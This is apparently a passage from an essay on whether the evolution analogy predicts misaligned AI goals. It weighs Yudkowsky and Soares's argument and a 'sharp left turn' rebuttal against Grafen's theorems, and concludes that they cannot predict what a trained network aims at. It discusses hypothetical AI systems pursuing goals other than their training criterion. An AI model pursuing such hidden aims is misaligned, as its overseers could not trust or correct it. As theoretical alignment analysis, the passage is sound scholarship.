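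In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that love and friendship depended on features of human evolution that gradient descent lacks, such as having to find mates and cooperate in groups of hunter-gatherers. They use these differences to argue against expecting human kindness in AI. Since they already accept that the two processes differ, critics who point out differences still have to show that those differences make an AI more likely to aim at the training criterion.

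*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* draws the opposite lesson from the human case. It argues that human intelligence was a success in evolutionary terms, since it enormously increased the number of copies of human genes. That is true, but it is compatible with Soares's first claim, because people can have many descendants without aiming to.

### Which premises the theorems support

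The argument from evolution has three premises: selection favoured fitness, humans don't aim at fitness, and training resembles selection closely enough for the same mismatch to arise in AI. Grafen's work supports the first premise in a limited sense, by identifying one quantity whose covariance with genes gives the expected change in their frequencies. The second premise rests on how people behave and what they say they want, not on a theorem.

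The comparison of assumptions can test only the third premise, and the answer depends on which conclusion one wants to carry over from biology. A single network with a fixed loss does not face the genetic obstacles that keep sickle-cell populations from individual optimality. This strengthens the case that it will behave, in training, as if it were maximizing its score, at least among similar networks. Self-play, changing rewards and self-generated data weaken that case. None of this helps to predict what the network aims at. Grafen's four links would hold equally well in a species whose members calculated their expected offspring before every decision and in one whose members simply followed hunger and pain.
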